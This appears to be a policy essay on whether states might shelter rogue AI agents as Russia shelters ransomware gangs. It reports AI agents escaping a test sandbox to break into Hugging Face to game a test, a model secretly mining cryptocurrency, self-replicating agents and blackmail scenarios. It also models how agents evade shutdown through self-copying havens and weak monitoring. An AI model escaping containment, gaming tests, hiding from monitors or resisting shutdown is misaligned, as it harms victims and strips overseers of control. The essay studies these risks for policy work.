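*UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government also dropped its plan to make other victims tell officials before paying, which would have given it a chance to block payments that broke sanctions. Under the new plan, they need to disclose a payment only afterwards. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours, but smaller ones will not have to report at all.

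Britain's ban on ransom payments may not deter many attacks. The government will not publish a full list of the infrastructure operators it covers, so criminals may not know whether a victim is allowed to pay. Many gangs also attack any organization with weak security, whatever its sector. They could therefore still attack a hospital, which would no longer be allowed to pay to recover its data. But the policy does not depend on Russian cooperation. If it works, attacking British hospitals will become less profitable even for gangs that nobody can arrest.

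### What have governments accepted?

Governments expect attacks to continue. Jones told the committee that "some attacks are going to get through", and *Alarming number of cyber attacks* (Firstenau, 2026) reports that the German interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, described the threat as "consistently high" in May 2026. This amounts to calling the threat endemic. But Jones's reason was that no defence works every time, and he complained that many victims had left basic security flaws unfixed. Governments would have to expect attacks for these reasons even if Russia arrested its hackers.

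There is little evidence that governments have stopped objecting to Russia's sheltering of cybercriminals. The US Treasury accused Russian intelligence of protecting ransomware criminals in April 2021, and an American official was still complaining about the haven in July 2026. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. *Holding cyber proxies to account*, a Chatham House paper (Hakmeh et al., March 2026), found that Russia often escapes legal responsibility because it is hard to attribute criminals' actions to a state. States increasingly respond by prosecuting individuals as part of wider campaigns to disrupt them.

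Governments have rarely put their objections ahead of other interests, though. Western governments have exchanged convicted hackers for their own citizens. In its December 2026 announcement, the British government said that most of the groups that attack the country are in Russia, but it made no demand of Moscow. The announcement concerned domestic law, so the omission is weak evidence of indifference. Still, a government that expected Russia to change would probably have less need to ban its own hospitals from paying ransoms.

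It is harder to judge whether governments have stopped trying to end cybercrime. American officials now speak of minimising harm, and Britain wants to be "the hardest place in the world" for ransomware, which would presumably lead some gangs to attack other countries instead. Epidemiologists would call these policies control rather than eradication. But the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, also promised to "put a stop to this extortion racket". There is also little evidence in earlier policies that governments ever aimed to end cybercrime, since prosecutors who wanted to convict a hacker in 2015 were not necessarily trying to eradicate hacking.

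Some people in Washington had become fatalistic before the policy changed. Third Way described a "mindset that punishing the attackers is futile" and argued against it. The group was campaigning for more enforcement, so it had a reason to stress how discouraged officials were.

Shelter did influence how police work. The clearest example is Britain, where police arrest suspects at home but rely mainly on disruption against Russian-speaking gangs, who are harder to reach. Without shelter, police would probably still seize servers, because that is quicker than building a criminal case, but they could also arrest more of the people running them.

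The growing harm from ransomware to hospitals, schools and infrastructure is a more likely trigger for the change in policy than shelter, which does not explain the timing. Russia was already sheltering hackers years before the American review of 2021. Shelter had long limited what governments could do about cybercrime, and ransomware made them less willing to accept those limits.

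## What would shelter by a state do for a rogue AI agent?

In July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without permission. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. An agent is rogue if it acts without the permission or effective control of any person or organisation. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could switch them off. An agent that could run elsewhere would be harder to stop, and a state could give it somewhere to run by leaving it alone.

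### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. The agents had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets. Staff removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the break-in to the police. The company did not yet know whose agents they were.

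Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had been testing how well several models, including an unreleased prototype, could hack, and had left off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models were meant to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. They also used four accounts on other online services. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype and blocked its researchers from using it.

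*When AI Escapes* (Limbago, 2026) describes a disagreement about whether these agents were rogue. Some people stress that the agents got around restrictions to enter a network, while others see a failure of governance, because the agents were gaming a test that people had designed. Both descriptions can be true, since the agents were pursuing a goal that people had set, but nobody had permitted the break-in and OpenAI did not know about it at the time.

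The off switch was of little use because the hacking was over before OpenAI began investigating. The hacking took place between 9 and 13 July and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. OpenAI started its investigation on 19 July and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion. OpenAI now requires staff to pause a suspicious agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports.

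Still, the models never left OpenAI's computers, and they did not try to rent or seize others to run on. Once the company understood what had happened, it could deal with them without outside help. If the computers had been in a country that ignored foreign complaints, Hugging Face could still have repaired its own systems, but the models could have moved on to another victim.

### Self-sovereign agents

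Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe a kind of agent that its maker could not simply switch off. It would have four properties:

- Operational independence: it can carry out tasks without a person watching over it.
- Resource autonomy: it can obtain and spend enough money and computing to keep itself running, with no fixed sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on different computers, so no single party can easily shut it down.
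- Adaptive capability: it can change its methods and tools when conditions change.

Qu and colleagues assume that the agent keeps whatever goal its developer gave it, such as earning money, and that staying in operation serves that goal. The agent does not need to be conscious or want to survive.

Two conditions determine whether such an agent could last. First, its expected income must at least cover its running costs over some period, such as a week:

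E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Here E[R] is expected revenue. The costs are for running the AI model, using other paid software, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a nonstop week, and an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If one agent had matched both figures, it would have had about $32 left for all its other costs. But these were separate examples, and one week's earnings don't show that an agent could keep covering its costs.

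The second condition is that new copies must start working faster than others can shut copies down:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Each λ is a rate, such as copies per week. An agent that meets only the first condition can pay its bills, but its hosting company can still end it by closing one account. An agent that meets both can lose any one computer and keep running elsewhere. Starting a copy costs money, so an agent that barely covers its costs cannot replace many lost copies.

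### What has been shown so far

The most direct evidence is about an agent's ability to copy itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI models to break into deliberately weak computers and set up working copies of themselves there. Some attempts succeeded, and in one run a series of copies spread across several countries with no human help after the first instruction. A small model needed only one data-centre processor.

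The researchers had prepared the target computers, and nobody was trying to remove the copies. The experiment therefore shows that models can copy themselves when told to, but not that they can do it faster than defenders can remove the copies. It also did not test whether a model would try this unprompted.

The evidence on income is weaker. Qu and colleagues cite tests in which agents earned more than they cost, but mostly on single tasks that someone had set for them. In an open market, an agent would have to find customers, get paid and notice when a line of work stopped being profitable. Websites also check for automated users and ban them, and criminals could trick an agent into handing over its money.

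That assessment dates from March 2026. The July incident suggests that models had since become better at working for days in unfamiliar systems whose owners were trying to keep intruders out. But OpenAI was paying for the computers, so the incident doesn't show whether the agents could have supported themselves.

Some developers are trying to build agents that can both support and copy themselves. COAI Research describes Automaton, a published program meant to earn money, rewrite its own code and start "child" agents when it does well. Its existence shows that people want to build such agents, but not that any copy has covered its own costs for long, let alone survived a serious effort to remove it.

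### How one haven could restock the rest

According to the reservoir argument, cybercriminals in one haven can resupply the rest of the world. The argument may apply more directly to software that can copy itself. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue agent are running in countries that cooperate against it. Each week every copy starts one more copy, and then hosting companies and police remove three quarters of the total. The 1,000 copies become 2,000 and then 500, so the number halves every week and the copies are gone after about ten weeks.

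If there is also a haven that runs 100 copies, which nobody removes, and has no room for more, each of those copies starts one new copy a week on a computer abroad. If N copies are running in the cooperating countries one week, (2N + 100) ÷ 4, or N/2 + 25, are running there a week later. The number stops falling at 50.

| Week | Copies in cooperating countries, no haven | Copies in cooperating countries, one haven of 100 |
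|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 525 |
| 2 | 250 | 288 |
| 4 | 63 | 109 |
| 8 | 4 | 54 |
| 12 | 0 | 50 |

If the cooperating countries removed every copy on their territory in one day, 25 would be back within a week and about 44 within three. If they removed 90% of copies each week instead of 75%, the number on their territory would settle at about 12. But if the haven switched off its 100 copies, the other 50 would disappear in about six weeks with no extra effort from the cooperating countries.

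The haven is the only place where new copies outpace takedowns, but that is enough to keep the agent going everywhere. Qu and colleagues argue that control by governments and large companies "affects prevalence, not existence" of self-sovereign agents. In this example, their claim holds only if the haven exists.

But the result depends on the assumptions. If people released ten new agents a week in the cooperating countries, about five copies would persist there even with no haven, much as new ransomware gangs keep replacing old ones. If the authorities removed less than half of the copies each week, their number would grow with or without a haven.

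Removing even half could be difficult, because defenders have to find the copies first. Axios reports that when Anthropic, another AI company, tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Those attacks took place inside the company's own systems, and copies on strangers' computers would probably be harder to find.

Exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, suggest that containing rogue AI agents could depend on one country's cooperation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants played senior American officials facing a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, which turned out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. They judged that stopping the agents' spread would require rapid cooperation with China. But if China had launched the attack, they would have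 wanted to prepare for a military confrontation with it, which would have been hard to do while also seeking its cooperation.

Only about a third of the roughly 50 participants were current or former officials, and the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread around the world. The exercises are therefore not evidence of how likely this is, but they show that a government might lose time working out whether to treat another state as an enemy or a partner. Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it, even though the owner was willing to come forward.

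### What an agent needs, and what a state can provide

A rogue agent would need computers to run on, money to pay for them, a connection to the outside world, and people nearby who do not report it or shut it down. A state could provide these deliberately, its officials could sell them, or the state could fail to interfere.

| What the agent needs | What a state could grant | What officials could sell | What inaction would allow |
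|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Space in a state data centre | Protection for a company that hosts it | Private companies go on renting it servers |
| Money | Direct funding or a licensed exchange | Warning before its funds are frozen | Unlicensed exchanges go on converting its cryptocurrency |
| Connections | Access to the state's own networks | A promise not to disconnect it | Internet providers ignore foreign complaints |
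| People who do not report it | Orders to keep quiet | Protection from investigators | Staff have no duty to report it and no reason to |

A state could provide all four by doing nothing, if the country already has suitable computers for rent. The Russian server company Aeza and the exchange Cryptex served criminals for years without any known order from the Kremlin, and a paying agent could be one more anonymous customer. But no state can guarantee the agent's connections abroad, because other countries can block traffic from the state's networks.

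An agent's need for computing power limits where it could hide more than any other need. A ransomware developer can work on an ordinary laptop, but the most capable AI models need many specialised processors, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. In a country without such processors, someone would have to decide to import them. In the example, the number of copies abroad is proportional to the size of the haven, so a haven with room for only ten copies would sustain five elsewhere instead of 50.

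A small model is much easier to hide, because it can run on a single data-centre processor, which would fit in almost any office. But police in Germany can seize a hidden server if they find it, whereas a server in a haven keeps running even after its location is known, just as Dmitry Khoroshev of LockBit has stayed free since foreign governments named him. Small models are also generally less capable, though they are improving.

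Because a rogue agent needs hardware, other countries might be able to act against it inside a haven. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. If a state refused to shut down a rogue agent, whoever issued the licences could in principle let them expire for the chips there. Foreign police have no comparable power over a hacker sheltered in Russia. According to Axios, however, existing versions of the technology would need better protection against tampering, and every country with access to advanced chips would have to take part. Chips without the mechanism would keep working, so a haven with enough of them could ignore the licences.

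A state could also give up an agent more easily than a person. Bans on extraditing citizens do not cover software, and the authorities would only have to switch off the machines. But it would be harder to prove that they had given up the agent than that a defendant had arrived in court, because a copy of the AI model could sit on a disk, using no electricity, until somebody started it again.

### Could an agent survive without a state's help?

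Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, argue that technology could provide the protection that a state would otherwise have to give. They describe agents that use three kinds of infrastructure:

- Blockchains, which are shared records kept by thousands of computers. An agent can hold money there, and no single operator can freeze it or change the agent's instructions.
- Sealed areas inside processors. An agent's secret keys can stay there, where even the owner of the machine cannot read them.
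- Networks that pay many separate owners to lend their hardware, so that the agent does not depend on one hosting company.

Together, these could leave no single person or organization able to shut the agent down. A Russian official who chooses not to arrest a hacker still has the power to do so, but under Hu and Rong's arrangement, an official or company that wanted to stop the agent might not be able to. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) goes further and argues that such an agent never dies but "only goes bankrupt". Anyone could revive it by sending it money, as long as somebody kept the blockchain running.

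The example from Hu and Rong that comes closest to this ideal is Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own digital tokens to raise money and can create new agents. Hu and Rong say that even the developers cannot shut the agents down or obtain their keys. Another agent, Truth Terminal, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and supporters launched an associated token that was briefly worth $1 billion. But Truth Terminal reached its audience through an X account, which X could have suspended.

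Such agents may well be less durable than this suggests. Hu and Rong acknowledge that data centres and cables are under national jurisdiction, that the agents depend on token markets and hardware providers, and that a failure in any part of the system can affect them. Qu and colleagues add that most existing agents of this kind are fragile because they have a single source of income, usually a novelty cryptocurrency.

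The sealed processor also gives only limited protection. It stops the owner of a machine from looking inside, but the owner can still turn the machine off. The blockchain keeps the agent's money and records safe, but the AI model runs on ordinary processors that belong to someone. If every provider refused to run the model, the agent would still have its money but couldn't use it.

The larger weakness in the argument is the inference that if "no single party" can stop an agent, nobody can. Hu and Rong accept that several parties acting together might stop an agent that none of them could stop alone. Governments could order the providers on their territory to disconnect it, and most large providers would probably obey. The agent would then depend on providers who were hidden or lived where no government gave such an order. Decentralised technology may therefore reduce but not remove an agent's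 need for a haven, because providers in a haven could keep running the agent openly.

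## Would a state want to shelter or exploit a rogue AI agent?

By early December 2026 there was no public report of a state sheltering a rogue AI agent, so any answer is conjecture. In the incidents that made the news that autumn, the agents belonged to companies, and governments were among the victims. *OpenAI Bots Go Rogue Again, This Time On US Government Sites* (Greenbaum, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google had also admitted that their AI systems had gone rogue. *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle* (Siew, 2026) described agents that got into Australian government websites. Shelter could happen in secret, and even the host government might not know about it.

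### Four forms of shelter

A country could become a haven for an agent in several ways, and some of them need no decision by its government:

- Neglect. The agent rents servers in a country whose authorities do not look for it, cannot find it or ignore foreign complaints.
- Sale of services. An official or militia leader takes money to leave the agent alone.
- Quiet use. An intelligence service discovers the agent, lets it run and profits from what it does.
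- Open sponsorship. The government gives the agent computers or legal rights and defends this to other countries.

Neglect is probably the most likely outcome, because it doesn't require anyone to want the agent there. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from an unofficial US–China dialogue, Chinese contributor Qi Haotian points out that many developing countries lack the capacity to respond to crime that uses AI. Police who struggle with ordinary online fraud would hardly notice one rented server among thousands.

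Another contributor, Kyle Chan, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious groups seek out whichever country's AI systems have the fewest restrictions. Something similar could happen with hosting. An agent that compared providers by price and by how often they closed its accounts would gradually move towards permissive countries, even if it had no plan to find a haven.

But Chan also notes that the most powerful computing clusters are in the United States and China. Neglect in a poor country would therefore mostly help small models, because someone would probably notice the hardware a large one needs.

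The sale of services has plenty of precedents. Militias in Myanmar already sell protection to fraud compounds, which need guards and thousands of workers. A room of servers needs neither, and the agent could pay in cryptocurrency. The main doubt is whether an agent could earn enough to be worth protecting, and nobody has shown that it could. An official might also prefer to rob the agent, as the FSB officer Dmitry Demin robbed a hacker he was investigating, and the agent would be even less able to complain than the hacker was.

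### What a host could gain

Money is the simplest motive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares an unleashed AI agent to North Korea, which has stolen billions in cryptocurrency. The paper suggests an advanced agent could use the same methods on a larger scale, copying itself across data centres and paying for them with stolen funds. A poor government under heavy sanctions might shelter such an agent in return for a share of the money.

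The agent's access to other people's computers could be worth more to a state than its money. An intelligence service could copy whatever passed through the agent's server, much as somebody searched the GameOver Zeus botnet for government secrets. It could do this without controlling the agent or revealing that it was watching. This seems the most plausible kind of quiet use, at least for a while.

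An agent would also appeal to a state because sheltering it would be easier to deny. When a hacker has been named and is known to live in Voronezh, Russian officials have to explain why he is still free. An agent has no passport, and the host state could say, perhaps truthfully, that the agent had rented its servers from a private company under a false name.

Open sponsorship is harder to imagine, but *The Fugitive Model*, a 2026 commentary from Global Drafts, predicts "compute havens", countries that attract autonomous agents by letting them own property and sign contracts. Governments gave companies legal personality because it was useful for business, and they might extend it to software for the same reason. In 2025 the Law Commission, Britain's law reform body, raised legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option" for cases where nobody is liable for the harm an AI system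 causes. *The Fugitive Model* acknowledges that no state had yet tried to attract agents in this way.

The commentary also argues that once an agent had incorporated in a friendly country, shutting it down on a foreign server would become a diplomatic incident. That seems exaggerated. Police in Germany and the Netherlands routinely seize servers rented by foreigners, and incorporating in another country does not prevent this. Legal status would help an agent more with opening bank accounts and signing contracts.

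A registered agent would also be acting with its host's permission, so it would no longer strictly be rogue, though its victims abroad might not see much difference. A government can openly profit from a place that harms foreigners, as Laos does with the Golden Triangle zone. But that zone brings in buildings, jobs and visitors, whereas an agent would bring rent for computers and perhaps some taxes.

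### Why not run its own?

A government that wants an AI hacker can build its own or start from a published model, so it does not need a rogue one. If a rogue agent turns up on a server in its territory, officials can copy the weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) and switch the agent off. They would keep its skills without leaving an uncontrolled program running in the country. Sealed processors might stop them from reading an agent's secret keys, but few agents are likely to run entirely inside such hardware.

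A host state would be especially tempted to copy the weights if the agent came from a leading company's unreleased model, since that could be better than anything the state could train itself. Once it had a copy, the state would have less reason to shelter the original. But the copy would lack the agent's money, accounts and access to victims, so the state might let the original run until it had obtained those too.

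If a state gains effective control of a rogue agent, the agent becomes the state's own AI hacker, and the state is responsible for what it does. If the state tries to use the agent without that control, it is relying on a program that nobody can order to stop.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) expect states to build such hackers themselves. A MAICA would plan and carry out a cyberattack without human help. In their example, a government tells one to disrupt another country's election. The agent maps the electoral commission's network, breaks in, learns from stolen documents that the commission will print its voter rolls a week before the vote, and wipes the data and backups the day before printing.

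"Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure" gives two reasons why states would want MAICAs. A state could use one to coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel or water. A MAICA could also serve as a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the internet, which might appeal to small countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Both uses require an agent that attacks on the state's behalf and otherwise waits, and a rogue agent is poorly suited to that.

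In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military AI cyber agent (MAICA). They thought such an agent would be weakest in the final stage of an attack, when it must decide what to do inside an unfamiliar network. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face has largely answered that doubt, because OpenAI's agents carried out the whole operation without anyone telling them to.

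They worry more that states, afraid of falling behind, will deploy MAICAs before testing them properly and lose control of them. They also warn governments not to hand MAICAs to proxy groups for deniability, since such groups may lack the discipline to contain them. Russia's dealings with hackers suggest that some intelligence services would be tempted to do so anyway.

The first rogue agent that a state protects might be one the state made itself. OpenAI admitted within days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. An intelligence service making a similar admission would reveal a secret weapon, and perhaps an operation against the country it was asking for help. It could easily say nothing and hunt for the copies itself. Foreign victims would find this hard to distinguish from deliberate shelter.

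### Would Russia's terms work on an agent?

Russia's unspoken terms for its hackers work because the hackers live within reach of Russian police and want to stay free. Whether similar terms would work on an agent depends on how capable it is. Three levels matter here:

- A dependent agent runs on one host's computers and has no lasting copies elsewhere. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 were at this level.
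- A self-sovereign agent pays for itself and replaces the copies it loses.
- A dominant agent could keep running and do catastrophic damage even if governments worked together to stop it.

There is no clear public example of an agent at either of the two higher levels.

| Term | Hackers in Russia | A rogue agent | Where capability changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets spared | Russia and usually its neighbours | The host, if attacking it would cost the agent its computers | A self-sovereign agent with safe copies elsewhere has less reason to spare the host |
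| Payment | Bribes, and favours through relatives | Cryptocurrency, stolen data or computing | An agent can pay only once it earns more than it costs to run; a dominant one may not need to pay |
| Tasking | Officials ask, and can threaten prosecution | The host rewrites its instructions or hires it | Rewriting works on a dependent agent; a self-sovereign one has copies the host cannot reach |
| Punishment | Prison and loss of property | Shutdown of the copies in the country | Complete for a dependent agent, partial for a self-sovereign one, ineffective against a dominant one |
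| Blame | Police can name the hackers, and the state denies directing them | Investigators may find only servers | The more capable the agent, the more it looks like a state's weapon |

Ransomware developers write the rule against attacking local victims into their code, and an agent's developer could do the same. But an agent that can rewrite its own methods could drop the rule, and every later copy would lack it. An agent that chose its targets for what they held, as OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face, would spare a local company only if the company had nothing it could use or if robbing it would put the agent's servers at risk.

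A rogue agent might also steal from its host. Global Drafts describes an incident at the Chinese company Alibaba, where a model called ROME was being trained to carry out tasks. ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the company's processors to mining cryptocurrency, though its instructions mentioned neither. The AI researchers found out from the security team, after a firewall flagged the activity. Because this happened in training, it shows little about an agent that depends on its host's goodwill, but a government might hesitate to run such a program in a state data centre.

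Agents and criminals differ most in how they can be punished. An agent cannot go to prison, but one that depends on its host is easier to punish than any hacker. The host can switch it off in seconds without a trial, and can also inspect or alter it, which is far more power than FSB officers had over Maksim Yakubets.

A host can keep that power even when the agent has copies abroad. In the earlier example of a haven with 100 copies, the copies abroad died out once the host switched off its own. Such an agent depends on its host as much as a gang depends on Russia. It stops depending on that host when it finds a second haven, or when it makes copies faster than they are removed in every country. After that, no single host could end it, and two hosts could each blame the other for the harm.

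A host state's threat to shut down an agent works only if the agent takes it into account. A hacker fears prison whatever he is working on, but an agent would try to avoid shutdown only if staying in operation served its goal and it could work out what its host wanted. A badly designed agent might ignore a warning that any criminal would understand.

An agent that bribed officials could also blackmail them. An officer who takes bribes from a gang relies on its members to keep quiet, and four of the Perm card sellers talked. An AI agent could keep a record of every payment, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect an advanced one to read private communications and blackmail its opponents. An official who had protected the agent for a year might then be unable to stop for fear of being exposed.

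The terms suggest that a host has the most power over an agent when the agent is least useful. A dependent agent is easy to control but can do little that a government's own AI could not. A self-sovereign agent might bring in substantial money, but it would have less need to obey.

### Would rivals attack the haven?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that powerful states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their survival. A project could threaten them because its owner might use the AI to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. They expect the threat of sabotage to discourage reckless projects, and call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

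A state could respond to a rival's project in steps:

1. Spy on the developers.
2. Sabotage the training covertly, so that the model turns out badly.
3. Attack the data centre or its power supply openly with cyberattacks.
4. Attack them physically.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The theory is about large projects to build advanced AI, but its argument about lost control also applies to harbouring, because nobody controls a rogue agent in a foreign data centre. If the agent were dangerous enough, other states could use the same methods against it, and a host that expected this might shut it down first.

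Deterrence would depend on how dangerous the agent was, which is a problem for the theory. Russian-speaking gangs have disrupted hospitals and fuel supplies, and Western governments have responded with sanctions, indictments and server seizures. An agent that did similar damage would probably get a similar response. Governments would consider a missile strike only if they feared something much worse, but by then the agent might have copies in other countries, and destroying one data centre would achieve little. Deterrence would work best against an agent that was already frightening but still depended on one host.

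Deterrence also requires a host that knows about the agent and can weigh the risk. A government that has not noticed the agent cannot respond to a threat until someone tells it the agent is there. An officer or militia leader who sells protection collects the money himself, while the whole country bears the risk of an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM works only among rational actors, which is one reason they want to stop the smuggling of AI chips to what they call rogue regimes and extremists.

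Finding the target could also be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. In the Brookings collection, Michael O'Hanlon argues that AI is hard to regulate because computers lack the large, distinctive buildings that help inspectors verify arms control. They can both be right, since satellites can spot a warehouse full of processors but not a single server in an office. A small rogue agent would therefore be easier to hide than a large one, though also less worth attacking.

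A state might also attack another by mistake. An agent in one country could route its attacks through another, or a third party could fake the evidence. In the RAND exercises described by Smith and colleagues, participants thought any international response depended on finding out who was responsible. Chan recommends an emergency line between Washington and Beijing for such cases. A host that really had lost control of an agent could use the line to say so before the other side attacked, though this would help only if the other side believed it.

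#### If the agent has already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three methods that the United States might use against an agent at the dominant level, quickly, alone and with worldwide effect. It assumes that the AI is spreading worldwide and about to cause a catastrophe.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Near its peak, the pulse would put 500 volts into a wire one centimetre long. But the field from each explosion would exceed three quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and many data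 centres have similar protection. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which people would need in order to fight the AI.

Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The danger would be greater if the target were a haven, since its government would already have reason to expect an attack. Vermeer considers the method very unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

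The second method is to shut down the internet by disrupting the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, or by disconnecting cables and equipment. The internet has too many alternative routes for this to work completely, and the attempt would cripple essential services. The third method is to release specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue AI. Nobody knows whether they would succeed, and they might also escape human control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and try to prevent one.

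The study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. A host government could take these measures cheaply and without risking a war. Its cooperation would be far more useful than any weapon in the study, at least while the agent was in few enough countries for local measures to work.

Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), put less weight on striking first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they urge the United States to become more resilient and to prepare for rivals that use AI aggressively, however the technology develops. Dubber and Lazar similarly recommend manual controls for water and power systems, and paper copies of critical records. Such measures would reduce the damage without anyone having to find out whether the host was hostile, corrupt or merely unaware.

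### What states had agreed by late 2026

None of the main international statements of autumn 2026 deals with harbouring a rogue agent. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their text mentions AI systems that had got around the safeguards in their tests (President of Finland, 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*). That month President Trump met leading AI executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

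The Paris Call of 9 November goes into more detail. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries that signed it: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. An early report, Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), named only six but said others could still join. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. The United States and China, which have the most powerful computing clusters, did not.

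Two of the Paris Call's commitments come close to the problem. Developers promise to have ways to shut down AI models "within their control", which would cover an agent like OpenAI's in July 2026 but not one that had escaped to other people's computers. The signatories also see value in sharing timely information about serious "AI control incidents", and will explore whether they need a formal mechanism for cooperation. A warning could help a government that was unknowingly sheltering an agent, but the Call does not say what a country must do after receiving one. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, has complained that the Call lacks teeth.

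The UN's voluntary norm against states letting their territory be used for wrongful acts would be as awkward to apply to a rogue AI agent as it is to a private gang.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must be accountable for what they build, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Holding companies accountable could help if investigators can trace a rogue agent to its developer, even when the state hosting it refuses to act, but it would not help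 if a state had built the agent itself.

The Barbados summit also discussed shared regional pools of processors, so that poorer countries could build and test AI on their own terms. Some of these countries have the weakest cybercrime police, and the pools would give them computers that a rogue agent could use. Participants also called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks in these countries, but the reported proposals do not require countries to have such institutions before they get the processors.
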